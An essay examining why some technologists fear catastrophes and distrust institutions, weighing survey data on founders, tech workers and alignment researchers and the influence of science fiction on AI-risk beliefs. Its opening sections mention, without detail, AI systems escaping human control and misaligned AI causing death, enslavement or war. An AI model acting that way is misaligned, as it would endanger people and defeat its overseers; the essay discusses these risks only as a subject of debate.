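# Why some technologists are drawn to catastrophic risks and distrust institutions, and what their motives mean for their credibility

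## The people, the risks and the question of motive

Some of the people who build and finance computer technology give unusual weight to catastrophes that most people seldom think about, such as an AI system escaping human control, an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of civil order. Some are also openly hostile to governments, universities and the press. Critics, scholars and rival technologists attribute these tendencies to political values, temperament, science fiction, religious patterns of thought, thwarted ambition or commercial interest. These explanations matter because people use them to decide whose warnings to believe.

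Technologists include engineers, AI researchers, and technology founders and investors, and what is true of one group is often not true of the others. Engineers and their employers, for example, differ in their politics. *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley*, a polemic against technology billionaires in The Ideas Letter, cites a 2023 study of donations that found workers were far more liberal than their bosses.

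### Four groups

People who warn of AI catastrophe believe that machines more capable than their makers could end or wreck human life. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, traces the public argument of autumn 2026 to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who resigned from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and posted that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, called that estimate "not unreasonable". In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, as quoted by Wennerberg (2026) in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*,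 gave a chance of perhaps 20 per cent that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or side effects such as war. His figure is not an update of Hubinger's, because it includes outcomes other than extinction.

Accelerationists hold that technology, AI above all, should advance as fast as possible. Their best-known text is the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He foresees abundance and lists statism, bureaucracy, regulatory capture, ethics and sustainability under the heading "The Enemy". *Conjuring the End*, by the political theorist Elke Schwarz, argues that accelerationism and effective altruism are two sides of the same coin, and that both tell a story of doom and salvation that raises the value of AI companies. Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good with given resources, and it is a large funder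 of work on existential risk. Schwarz has a point about the money, but people with the same investors can still want opposite policies. Her classification of individuals is also out of date. She counts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as an accelerationist, but he publicly backed a call in September 2026 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the pace at which AI models gain new capabilities, according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026).

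Survivalists prepare for a collapse or plan to leave. The journalist Evan Osnos spent months among them and described them in a 2017 radio interview, Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*. Steve Huffman, a co-founder of the discussion site Reddit, had eye surgery so that he would not depend on contact lenses in a crisis, and kept motorcycles, guns and food. Antonio García Martínez, formerly of Facebook, bought five acres on an island in the Pacific Northwest and stocked it with generators and thousands of rounds of ammunition. Osnos found that survivalists came from both the left and the right, and that they thought more about the aftermath of a collapse than about what would trigger it. Some feared that workers who lost their jobs to automation would turn on the people who built it.

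Nobody has a good count of survivalists. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, has guessed that about half of the super-wealthy have some "apocalypse insurance". The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* reports that Mark Zuckerberg denies that the 5,000-square-foot shelter under his Hawaiian compound is a bunker. Others want to leave existing states. The investor Balaji Srinivasan promotes the "network state", a new country that begins online, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data company Palantir, has championed seasteads, which are ocean settlements beyond the reach of governments.

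Thiel is also the clearest case of someone who fears world government more than any technology. Tuddenham, working from recordings that Politico obtained, describes closed lectures Thiel gave in Nashville in September and October 2026. In them, Thiel presented AI regulation as a step towards a "one world government". He ties it to the Antichrist, a figure from Christian theology whom he imagines halting technological progress. Thiel sees regulation as the catastrophe itself, whereas accelerationists object to it because it delays abundance.

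One person can hold several of these positions. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had "guns, gold, potassium iodide", gas masks and land in Big Sur he could fly to. Harrison Dupré (2025) cites this remark alongside Thiel's New Zealand passport and property in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*.

### Risk, distrust and resentment

A tail risk is an event judged unlikely that would cause extreme harm, such as a homeowner's house burning down. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as the impact of a large enough asteroid. Whether something counts as a tail risk depends on how likely a person thinks it is, and Hubinger and the public disagree about the likelihood of AI catastrophe. He puts the odds at more than one in ten, which is hardly in the tail, so a theory about why some people dwell on remote possibilities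 does not yet apply to him.

An anti-establishment stance is the view that leading institutions are corrupt, incompetent or hostile, whichever party runs them. Unlike a partisan, who only wants the other party out of office, a voter with this stance thinks the courts, newspapers and ministries would be rotten under either party.

Distrust is a low expectation that an institution will be right or act well, and the institution's record may justify it. A patient whose clinic has twice mislaid her test results may call to check the third time without holding a grudge. Resentment is lasting anger at an institution or group that a person believes denied him respect or reward he deserved. An employee who still disparages his firm ten years after missing a promotion is resentful. Resentment can also exist without distrust, since a rejected applicant may loathe a university and still rely on its medical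 research.

Osnos's survivalists are a real example of distrust without resentment. Several told him they had lost faith in the government because of its poor performance during Hurricane Katrina, when the George W. Bush administration knew the storm was heading for an American city and still could not protect the people in it. Others were afraid for institutions, because they thought Americans were losing respect for the courts, the Constitution and the press, on which the survivalists' own contracts and fortunes depended. None of the reasons they gave involves a personal slight, though people do not tell a reporter everything they feel.

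### "Sci-fi" as a dismissal

Opponents of the AI warnings often call them science fiction. In *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, the technology critic Paris Marx (2026) writes that generative AI is harming people today and that readers need not waste time on "science fictional scenarios". The label also affects how people react to the warnings in public. When Wennerberg asked at a talk by Marx why campaigners against extinction and campaigners against data centres had so little to do with each other, the audience laughed.

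The word "sci-fi" can make two different claims about AI risk. One is that nothing like the feared machine exists or soon will. That was a fair claim for decades, and as late as October 2025 the BBC quoted the computer scientist Wendy Hall saying that AI was "nowhere near human intelligence". By the end of 2026, AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research there, so they already help build their successors. None of this proves that AI will kill anyone, since a very capable system might also be controllable, and people who warn of catastrophe have to address control separately. But calling the risk "sci-fi" is no longer enough to dismiss it, and critics who use the word still have to say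 which step in the argument fails.

The other claim is that the fear comes from novels and films. This is a claim about the fear's origin, and it doesn't set pessimists apart, because California's technological optimism also drew on novels.

### From the counterculture to the 2020s

Silicon Valley's suspicion of authority is older than the web. In his 1984 book *Hackers*, the journalist Steven Levy attributed a common ethic to three generations of programmers, beginning with students at MIT in 1959. Its six rules included "Mistrust Authority – Promote Decentralization" and the principle that hackers should be judged by their hacking, not by degrees, age, race or position. In *How Digital Technology Found Utopian Ideology*, the historian Fred Turner describes how Stewart Brand, who had founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, an influential guide for the hippie counterculture, read the book and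 helped to bring about 150 hackers together for a weekend north of San Francisco. The hackers disagreed about whether software should be free, but they agreed that anyone who got in the way of their computing was a bureaucrat and not a legitimate authority. Reporters then described them as cultural rebels, although Brand had until recently had only brief contact with the industry. Turner concludes that organisers and journalists deliberately linked computing to the counterculture, and that nothing in the machines made the link inevitable.

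The classic account of the result is Barbrook and Cameron's 1995 essay *The Californian Ideology*, which described a fusion of "the free-wheeling spirit of the hippies and the entrepreneurial zeal of the yuppies", held together by faith that information technology would set people free. They tied it to the working life of the engineers, programmers and designers they called the virtual class, who enjoyed good pay and control over their hours but worked on fixed-term contracts with no security. These workers could not challenge the market they depended on, and they resented authorities who encroached on their autonomy. Hostility to the state let them draw on both the New Left, which disliked government for funding the military, and the New Right, which disliked it for meddling with markets. In fiction, hippies had the dream of an ecological "ecotopia", and free-marketeers had the space traders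 and rugged individualists of Asimov and Heinlein. Barbrook and Cameron also pointed out that the creed fitted the facts badly, since federal money had sustained the internet for most of its first twenty years.

According to *The Internet Revolution*, Silicon Valley's boosters dismissed the essay as the work of "looney lefties". The essay's argument is suggestive, but it is a polemic built from history and quotation, without any systematic study of what technologists believed. Turner objects that this kind of criticism treats class as the source of an ideology and does not explain how ideas and machines came together. *Rewriting the Californian Ideology*, written from inside the technology world and published in American Affairs in 2025, goes further and argues, partly from surveys of founders, that the libertarian label never fitted well.

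During the 2010s, the technology industry lost whatever unity it had. Protests against Google's commuter buses in 2013, anger over the 2016 election and the Cambridge Analytica data scandal of 2018 turned public opinion against the industry. According to American Affairs, it then split into subcultures that disagree about the state. Effective altruists tend to work with government and think it basically sound, while the New Right, whose views influenced Vice President JD Vance, wants to remake institutions.

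Much of the AI-safety movement developed among effective altruists and in the rationalist community, a network around the forum LessWrong that focuses on reasoning well and on AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought concern about AI risk to a wide readership in 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the starkest case for that concern in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

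The technology right developed differently. In *'Change the World' idealism is dying in Silicon Valley*, Weber (2026), who edited a magazine of the dot-com boom, remembers Andreessen as a cheerful internet idealist with liberal politics. He dates the final break to the Covid years. Since then, he writes, the new techno-optimism has turned into support for government-backed capitalism and military technology, and Andreessen's firm has spent more than $115 million on the 2026 midterm elections. The technology right is hostile to regulators, universities and a press it considers unfair, but it is not anti-state in the sense of 1995, since it seeks defence contracts and finances campaigns.

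### Three separate questions

All sides in these quarrels attribute their opponents' views to motive. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, presents extinction warnings as a way for insiders to claim that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Thiel told his Nashville audience that Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV had taken up AI to boost their popularity, and that effective altruism had "brainwashed" many people working on it. Thiel's critics reply that his Antichrist looks a lot like the people who want to regulate his businesses.

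Such remarks mix up three questions that call for different evidence. Biography, psychology and sociology can help explain what caused a belief. Whether the belief is justified depends on the reasons for it, which in the case of AI concern what the systems can do and whether anyone can control them. How others should treat the believer, including whether to listen to him, hire him, put him on television or ridicule him, also depends on his honesty, competence and conduct. Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to judge whether a belief is justified by what caused it, although a person's motives can properly affect how far others rely on testimony they cannot check.

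In the Coxon affair, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) judges Coxon's claims separately from the attacks on him. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus rejects the prediction that humanity might be gone within five years, while also defending Coxon against false statements about how long he had worked at Anthropic and against the charge, made without real evidence, that he was a Democratic operative. Ball calls Coxon a junior researcher, but Marcus thinks "entry-level" is an absurd description of someone who had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. He treats Coxon's experience as evidence of what people inside the two companies think, and gives it less weight when Coxon forecasts beyond his expertise.

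When acquaintances told Max Levchin, another co-founder of PayPal, their plans for the apocalypse, he asked how much they had given to their local homeless shelter. He was criticizing their conduct without disputing their odds, so the criticism would hold even if the odds were right.

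## What surveys show about the politics and temperament of technologists

Osnos's survivalists and Thiel's lectures are a poor guide to what an ordinary founder or programmer believes. Malhotra (2023), in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, describes two ways to study the ideology of Silicon Valley. One is to read the industry's intellectual figures, which turns up "arcane and idiosyncratic" worldviews that may never affect politics. The other, which surveys use, is to ask where its leaders stand on the issues that already divide American voters. Surveys include far more people than essays and profiles do, but most cover taxes, regulation and values, and very few cover catastrophe.

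### Founders in 2017

The best evidence on founders comes from *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019). The researchers drew names at random from Crunchbase, a database of the technology industry, and in February 2017 tried to reach 4,245 founders and chief executives. Of these, 691 (16 per cent) answered, and the analysis covers the roughly 600 who were American citizens or residents. Most were millionaires. In the same week the researchers surveyed 1,152 donors to the two main parties and 1,636 members of the public. A year later they also surveyed Stanford undergraduates.

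The founders were Democrats by a wide margin: 75 per cent had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9 per cent Donald Trump. Most also backed universal health care even if it meant higher taxes (82 per cent) and favoured raising taxes on people who earn more than $250,000 a year (76 per cent). But they were close to Republicans on regulation and labour. Eighty-two per cent wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers. Seventy-four per cent wanted labour unions to lose influence, compared with 33 per cent of Democratic citizens and 18 per cent of Democratic donors.

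To check that this mixture was real, the researchers also asked people to pick one of four statements, each combining a view on regulation with a view on redistribution. The table shows the percentage of each group that chose each combination.

| Group | Regulate tightly and redistribute | Redistribute without tight regulation | Regulate tightly without redistribution | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
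| Technology entrepreneurs | 17.9 | 60.1 | 2.8 | 19.3 |
| Democratic donors | 62.6 | 34.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Republican donors | 2.8 | 20.9 | 1.6 | 74.7 |
| Democrats in the public | 53.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Republicans in the public | 28.8 | 34.5 | 9.3 | 27.4 |
| Millionaires in the public | 31.8 | 30.3 | 9.1 | 28.8 |

Fewer than one in five founders chose the last column, the one a libertarian would choose. Among founders, 23.5 per cent said they would like to live in a society where government provided only defence and policing, compared with 62.5 per cent of Republican citizens and a surprising 43.8 per cent of Democratic citizens. Only 5.1 per cent of Democratic donors agreed, so founders were friendlier to the minimal state than other wealthy backers of their party.

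Founders also doubted the government's competence. More of them disagreed than agreed that it runs social programmes for poor people well, and they preferred private organisations to run such programmes with public money. Despite this distrust, they wanted the state to spend more. Nothing in these answers suggests resentment, but the main policy questions covered redistribution, regulation, globalisation and social issues, not universities or the press.

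The survey has some clear limits. Founders whose companies had shut down were harder to reach, so the sample over-represents successful founders. The typical respondent ran a company of about a hundred people, so the results describe the industry's middle ranks better than its billionaires. All respondents answered within a few weeks of Trump's first inauguration.

### Conviction or self-interest

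In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, Ferenstein acknowledges a cynical reading of these findings, that technology leaders are "simply opportunistically liberal". On this reading, a founder loses little by supporting gay marriage, while a rule about drivers' contracts could put his company out of business. Broockman and colleagues argue instead that people who go into technology already share lasting values that shape their opinions on many issues, in this case a liking for markets and entrepreneurs.

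They tested the two explanations by including questions about industries in which founders had no stake. They asked half the respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and 93 per cent of founders thought it was. They asked the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday, and 96 per cent of founders thought it was. Most of the public, Democrats and Republicans alike, thought the florists were being unfair. If founders were only defending their own industry, they should have been much less forgiving of florists. Founders were also nearly as keen to weaken public-sector unions (72 per cent) as private-sector ones (76 per cent), although public-sector unions cost them little.

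A further experiment varied the wording of a statement that government regulation of business does more harm than good. Founders agreed more strongly when the statement named the technology industry, but agreement rose at least as much among Democratic donors, who lacked the founders' stake in it. The researchers take this as evidence against self-interest. However, when the statement named banks, founders' agreement fell by half a point on a four-point scale, compared with a fifth of a point among Democratic citizens. When it named drug companies, founders' agreement also fell significantly more than that of Democratic donors. Founders were therefore more tolerant of regulation when it applied to other industries, so their views may reflect some self-interest as well as principle.

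The student survey helps separate the two, because undergraduates do not yet have companies to protect. Among computer science majors at Stanford, 57 per cent chose redistribution without tight regulation, close to the founders' 60 per cent, while only 39 per cent of biology majors did. The computer scientists also agreed with founders about florists and Uber, but their views on unions were like those of other Democrats. A liking for markets seems to come before the career and hostility to unions later, perhaps from the experience of managing people or from an interest in keeping labour costs down. Broockman and colleagues point out that students can anticipate their future interests, and that their surveys cannot establish causation. But students who expected to become rich and cared only about their own interests would be unlikely to support higher taxes on the wealthy.

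### The richest hundred

Billionaires rarely answer questionnaires. For *A class for itself* (2021), Brockmann, Drews and Torpey approached everyone on the Forbes list of the 100 richest people in technology and got one interview, so they studied what these people publish. They collected 49,790 tweets in late 2018 and early 2019 from the 30 who had verified Twitter accounts in English, and compared them with the same number from a random sample of American users. They also read 17 letters by members of the group for the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth, and the mission statements of 60 of their charitable foundations.

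Brockmann and colleagues counted words in the billionaires' tweets, their Giving Pledge letters and the foundations' statements. The billionaires used words related to merit in 4,633 tweets, about twice as many as ordinary users did (2,267), and wrote about the future in more positive terms. Their Giving Pledge letters contained religious words at half the rate of letters from other rich signatories. Neither "government" nor "state" was among the fifty most common words in the foundations' statements, even though the foundations mostly work on education and research, which governments largely pay for. Brockmann and colleagues conclude that the technology elite shares a meritocratic and missionary outlook and has a contradictory relationship with democracy.

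Word counts are rough evidence for conclusions of this kind. The list of merit words includes "great", "value" and "important", and the list for democracy includes "popular", "conference" and "march", so a tweet about a great new product at a conference in March would count as a remark about both. The claim about democracy depends on how often words for money and words for democracy appear together. The correlation was 0.01 for the billionaires and 0.05 for other users, and the researchers interpret the lower figure as a denial that money and democracy are connected. But people can leave a subject out of a tweet without denying its connection to another, and the researchers concede that they cannot tell strategic communication from belief.

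The tweets all come from thirty accounts, so their number also makes the sample seem larger than it is. A computer program could tell the billionaires' tweets from other people's about 80 per cent of the time, which Brockmann and colleagues treat as a sign of a distinct social class. But the billionaires' most frequent words included company names such as Tesla and Airbnb, so the program may partly have learned to recognise where people work.

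Tweets can reveal a person's favourite themes, tone and open quarrels. They are good evidence of what he, or a publicist writing in his name, wants the public to hear, but poor evidence of what he privately believes. Silence on a subject proves very little, because someone who has built a shelter under his house, for example, has good reasons not to advertise it. The billionaires also don't represent engineers, since only 46 of the hundred had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 22 had never attended a university.

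### Employees in America and Europe

Programmers in the United States are further to the left than founders. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech*, the political scientist Niels Selling describes a study of American technology workers that he wrote with Pontus Strimling. They compared employees across eighteen sectors and found that only people in arts and entertainment were more liberal than technology workers. No sector had employees with stronger anti-establishment views, by which Selling means a distaste for established authority, shown by rejecting mainstream media and criticising the two-party system. Technology leaders were less conservative than leaders in other industries, but the gap between them and their own staff was the fourth largest of the eighteen sectors. These rankings don't show how far apart the sectors are.

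Selling and Strimling traced the pattern to the profession rather than the firms, which suggests that a programmer at a bank would resemble one at Google. Selling mentions early immersion in online culture, university education and high intelligence as possible causes, but says the real one is unclear. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Why AI is so alert to racism*, Strimling describes technology workers as a new middle-class layer that uses its privileged position within capitalism to reform it. These explanations are conjectures, but the finding matters for the argument about distrust because the most anti-establishment workforce in America leans left, while the anti-establishment technologists in the news are mostly investors on the right.

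*Let that sink in* uses two large international surveys, the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, to test whether the American pattern holds in other countries. Outside the United States, technology workers were again culturally liberal, but their economic views and anti-establishment sentiment differed from those of their American counterparts. If a general "engineer's personality" explained the distrust alone, the distrust should appear in every country. Something about American politics or the American industry therefore seems to be part of the cause.

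Be'ery and Epstein (2023), in *The High-Tech Elite*, studied the values underneath political opinions in Europe. They used the European Social Survey for 2012 to 2020, which includes the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard questions about basic values. The questions place people on two axes. One sets openness to change against conservation (tradition and security), and the other sets self-enhancement (achievement and power) against self-transcendence (concern for others). Be'ery and Epstein compared information-technology specialists with the general population and with other professional elites, controlling for country and year. The specialists valued openness and self-enhancement more than the general population did. They also scored higher on universalism (concern for people in general and for nature) and lower on benevolence (concern for those close to them). In other elites, these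 two values moved in the same direction.

The survey did not ask about human extinction, though a preference for humanity at large over the people nearby would be consistent with worrying about it. That preference also recalls Levchin's question about the homeless shelter. The differences the survey found are averages over very large groups, and they shrank once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and income. So part of what looks like a technologist's outlook is shared by educated young men in general.

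The 2025 journal version, also called *The high-tech elite*, confirms that European technology workers hold liberal values but finds differences among them. Developers, who design and write software, are more open to change and less conservative than their colleagues. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future* (2025), people in support and quality assurance have more in common with managers and other professionals than with developers. A statement about "tech workers" may therefore be true of developers but not of their colleagues in support and quality assurance.

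### People who work on AI risk

The surveys so far include few people who study catastrophe for a living. In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that about 55 per cent of the researchers and 80 per cent of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent. Only four researchers and two effective altruists were conservatives. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the researchers and by about two to one among the effective altruists.

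The questionnaire included the Big Five, the standard model of personality, which scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions). Both groups scored above the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest difference in neuroticism. AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to these causes. That would support the common theory that people fear AI because they are anxious by nature.

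The evidence for it is weak. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) took its general-population figures from the paper that validated the personality questions, and that paper's participants all appear to have been Brazilian. The 2018 EA Survey, a much larger poll of effective altruists, produced a different result. About 1,500 people answered its personality questions, and the analysts compared them with people of the same age and sex. Men in the survey were less neurotic than other men, by nearly 0.4 of a standard deviation for those in their twenties and thirties, a small to medium difference. Younger men and older women were more conscientious than their peers. The respondents were also less extraverted and less agreeable than the effective altruists in AE Studio's sample.

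The results differ partly because the questions did. The EA Survey measured each trait with only two items, and one of those for agreeableness asked whether people were "critical, quarrelsome". Many effective altruists said they were, though they also described themselves as sympathetic and warm. AE Studio's test had no such item. Differences in commitment do not seem to explain the gap in neuroticism, because the EA Survey's most active volunteers were no more neurotic than the rest. The EA Survey is the better guide to effective altruists in 2018, because it had a larger sample and matched people by age and sex. It did not study alignment researchers separately, so the claim that they have an anxious temperament depends on one small sample and a doubtful comparison group.

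The EA Survey also tested whether personality predicts which causes people care about, comparing support for work on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other existential risks with support for work on poverty and mental health. Personality made little difference. People less inclined to imagine themselves in another person's place gave somewhat more priority to existential risks, but the link was weak, though it remained after controlling for age and sex. Effective altruists resemble each other in many ways, so the figures may understate how much personality affects who joins the movement.

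AE Studio's results on moral values are easier to interpret. Its test measured traditionalism, compassion and liberty, which combines resistance to government control with support for the right to personal wealth. Both groups scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. Most people scored near the middle on liberty, though the researchers leaned slightly towards it and the effective altruists slightly away. Neither group liked taking risks, and more than 70 per cent of respondents showed very little tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Such patience fits a concern for the distant future, but it could be either a cause or a result of that concern.

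More than 60 per cent of the alignment researchers supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Berg and colleagues then used a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict each researcher's answer from their personality and values. The liberty score contributed more to the prediction than any other trait. In a later reply to readers, Berg wrote that liberty "generally mediates" willingness to support a pause. The method can't support that claim, because it shows that a score helped to predict the answers, but not in which direction or why. The question also made no reference to government and combined a full stop and a slowdown in a single answer, so the result doesn't establish that researchers who value liberty are more wary of a government-enforced pause, though that would be a natural guess.

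Readers of the results also complained about how AE Studio had found its respondents. It posted links on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible person. One reader had given up on the survey because it was long and asked about things he did not care about. He expected those who finished it to be more junior and less involved in the field. Another had heard of it through AI Safety Camp, a training programme that needed money at the time, and had taken part largely to win the donation for it. The camp was the charity the researchers chose most often. The second reader also found in the public data that about 55 per cent of researchers who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75 per cent of those who had not.

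Berg replied that only seven of the 124 participants had reported a connection with the camp, that about 80 per cent were receiving funding for their work, and that about 75 per cent had done it for more than a year. These figures show that the sample did not consist of hobbyists. But the participants were volunteers from two forums and may not represent the field, and the difference between published and unpublished researchers shows that the headline figure can change depending on who responds.

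Most researchers in the survey did not expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did. They were also more hopeful about progress on alignment than they believed their colleagues to be. Even insiders, then, overestimated how alarmed their own community was, which does not fit well with the image of a community gripped by doom. These answers date from early 2024, before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026, so they are not a reliable guide to the field's present forecast.

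The effective altruists misjudged each other in a similar way. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk but wrongly predicted that the others would put AI risk first. A member of the EA Survey team objected to this in the discussion below AE Studio's report. In the EA Survey's larger samples, people who worked for effective-altruist organisations or directly on the movement's causes gave the highest priority to AI and biosecurity, while less committed members preferred global poverty. The questions also differed, as AE Studio's respondents rated how promising each cause was and the EA Survey's rated how much priority it should get. In both surveys, a large part of the movement cared more about poverty or animals than about catastrophic risks.

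### Votes and donations since 2024

In 2017, most of the Democratic donors in Broockman's survey expected technology entrepreneurs to gain influence in the party, and almost none expected them to lose it. In January 2025, the heads of Meta, Alphabet and Apple stood beside Trump at his inauguration. The Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics* calls the rightward shift among donors well documented. But in 2024, employees of the same three companies gave overwhelmingly to Democratic candidates. Selling and Strimling had measured a gap between owners and staff, which has probably grown since.

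Donations are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers because they cost money, but they have weaknesses too. Most employees give nothing, and those who give are likely to be more partisan than their colleagues. Dollar totals mainly reflect the choices of a few very rich people. The midterm spending by Andreessen's firm would outweigh the gifts of thousands of engineers, yet it shows the preferences of a handful of partners. An executive may also attend an inauguration partly to stay on good terms with whoever holds power.

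No survey since 2017 seems to have asked a comparable sample of founders how they vote, so it is unclear whether the typical founder has moved to the right or only a few prominent ones have. On an index of support for regulation from 0 to 1, the mostly Democratic founders surveyed in 2017 were already within 0.05 points of Republican donors. This suggests that a founder could have switched parties without changing his views on any issue, just by coming to care more about regulation than about health care or abortion.

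### Portraits that do not match the numbers

The portrait of the founder as a libertarian matches the surveys least well, at least for the 2010s. Founders disliked regulation and unions, which is probably why they were called libertarian, but most of them wanted higher taxes on people like themselves. Their answers partly match the mixture that Barbrook and Cameron described, but they also show support for redistribution, which the two critics did not expect.

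Surveys also give little support to the idea of a single "tech" worldview. Critics who infer the beliefs of "Silicon Valley" from a billionaire's manifesto overlook American programmers, who are further to the left than almost any other workforce in the country and donate to Democrats. It is also hard to explain the fear of AI as a project of the technology right when only four of the 125 alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed were conservatives.

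The stereotype of the anxious doomsayer is harder to judge. AE Studio's figures support it, but the EA Survey's figures count against it. Neither survey followed people over time, so their data can't show whether anxiety came before or after an interest in AI. A researcher who has concluded that his field may kill everyone has reason to be anxious, whatever his temperament was before.

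## How fiction and expected-value reasoning draw attention to extreme risks

The survey evidence suggests that temperament and political values explain little of why some technologists dwell on extreme risks. Two other explanations concern how people come to notice unlikely dangers. One is that novels and films have made certain disasters easy to picture. The other is expected-value reasoning, in which a large enough disaster can outweigh a common one even when its probability is tiny.

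### Novels and films as influences

Some founders say which books influenced them. Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in 2018 that Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels were fundamental to the creation of SpaceX, his rocket company. In the novels, a mathematician foresees the fall of a galactic empire and founds a distant colony to shorten the dark age that will follow. Musk makes much the same case for settling Mars, as a safeguard for civilisation. Thiel's Palantir is named after the seeing-stones in *The Lord of the Rings*, but the name is evidence only that someone at the company liked Tolkien.

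Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, used the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to describe how literature influenced his life and work. *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study that interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading, found that literature had played a part in their research focus, their choice of career and their thinking about ethics and future societies. However, twenty interviews can't show that books make anyone afraid.

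A taste for science fiction is also too common among scientists to explain much. In *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations* (2022), 93 per cent of 239 astronomers and space scientists surveyed at a British conference liked or loved the genre. If AI researchers are similar, this enthusiasm can't explain why some fear catastrophe and others do not. A better test would be whether colleagues who read different amounts of science fiction, or different books, differ in how much they worry.

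The fear of AI also has technical origins. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces it to early cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the field, warned in a 1960 essay that the "dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level.

People's own accounts of what influenced them are weak evidence. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) discusses psychological theories in which people mostly produce their reasons after making up their minds. A founder who credits a novel or a calculation may be choosing, years later, the explanation that suits his present plans.

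### Yudkowsky's warning about fictional evidence

If fiction does distort judgement, it probably does so through the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After news of a plane crash, flying feels more dangerous, though the odds have hardly changed. Nobody has real memories of a machine takeover, so the examples that come to mind are from films. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) describes interviews with 22 people who attended a match between humans and a machine at the board game Go. When asked about AI, most interviewees described watching science-fiction films.

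Yudkowsky, who belongs to the community that critics accuse of this habit, criticized it in detail in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He had coined the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. He complained that when he introduced the subject of advanced AI, people brought up the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time.

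Yudkowsky's main objection is that stories have no probabilities in them. A forecaster can spread her expectations over many outcomes and admit ignorance about the rest, whereas a novelist has to pick one. He illustrated this with a parody whose hero has a 30 per cent chance of carrying a titanium sword, a 20 per cent chance of carrying an iron crowbar and a 45 per cent chance of carrying a black discus. A finished story leaves out the alternatives, and the reader takes in dozens of separate guesses as a single package. Writers also choose outcomes for drama. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that films don't show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning because it wouldn't be entertaining, though it may be far more probable than heroes beating back robots.

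Yudkowsky also argued that starting from a film skips most of the work of answering a question. When there are a vast number of possible answers, the hard part is finding the few that deserve attention. He measured the evidence needed in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities left. Someone who asks whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has jumped to a claim that needs about 100 bits of evidence without having gathered the first 98.

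Yudkowsky wrote that a film can be "cognitively available" to viewers who do not believe it, and that people then cite it as if it were a historical precedent. Viewers did not believe the *Terminator* story enough to hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, when its nuclear war breaks out. Yudkowsky admitted that he had once treated fiction as evidence himself. Someone had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that brain-computer interfaces would not raise intelligence much. He replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character as if the man were real.

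Fiction can distort judgment in either direction, which complicates the accusation against his community. A viewer who has watched heroes defeat the machines many times may be too hopeful, and another may dismiss a serious argument because it reminds him of Arnold Schwarzenegger. Still, the essay doesn't clear his community, because people can know about a bias and still fall into it, as his own lapse shows.

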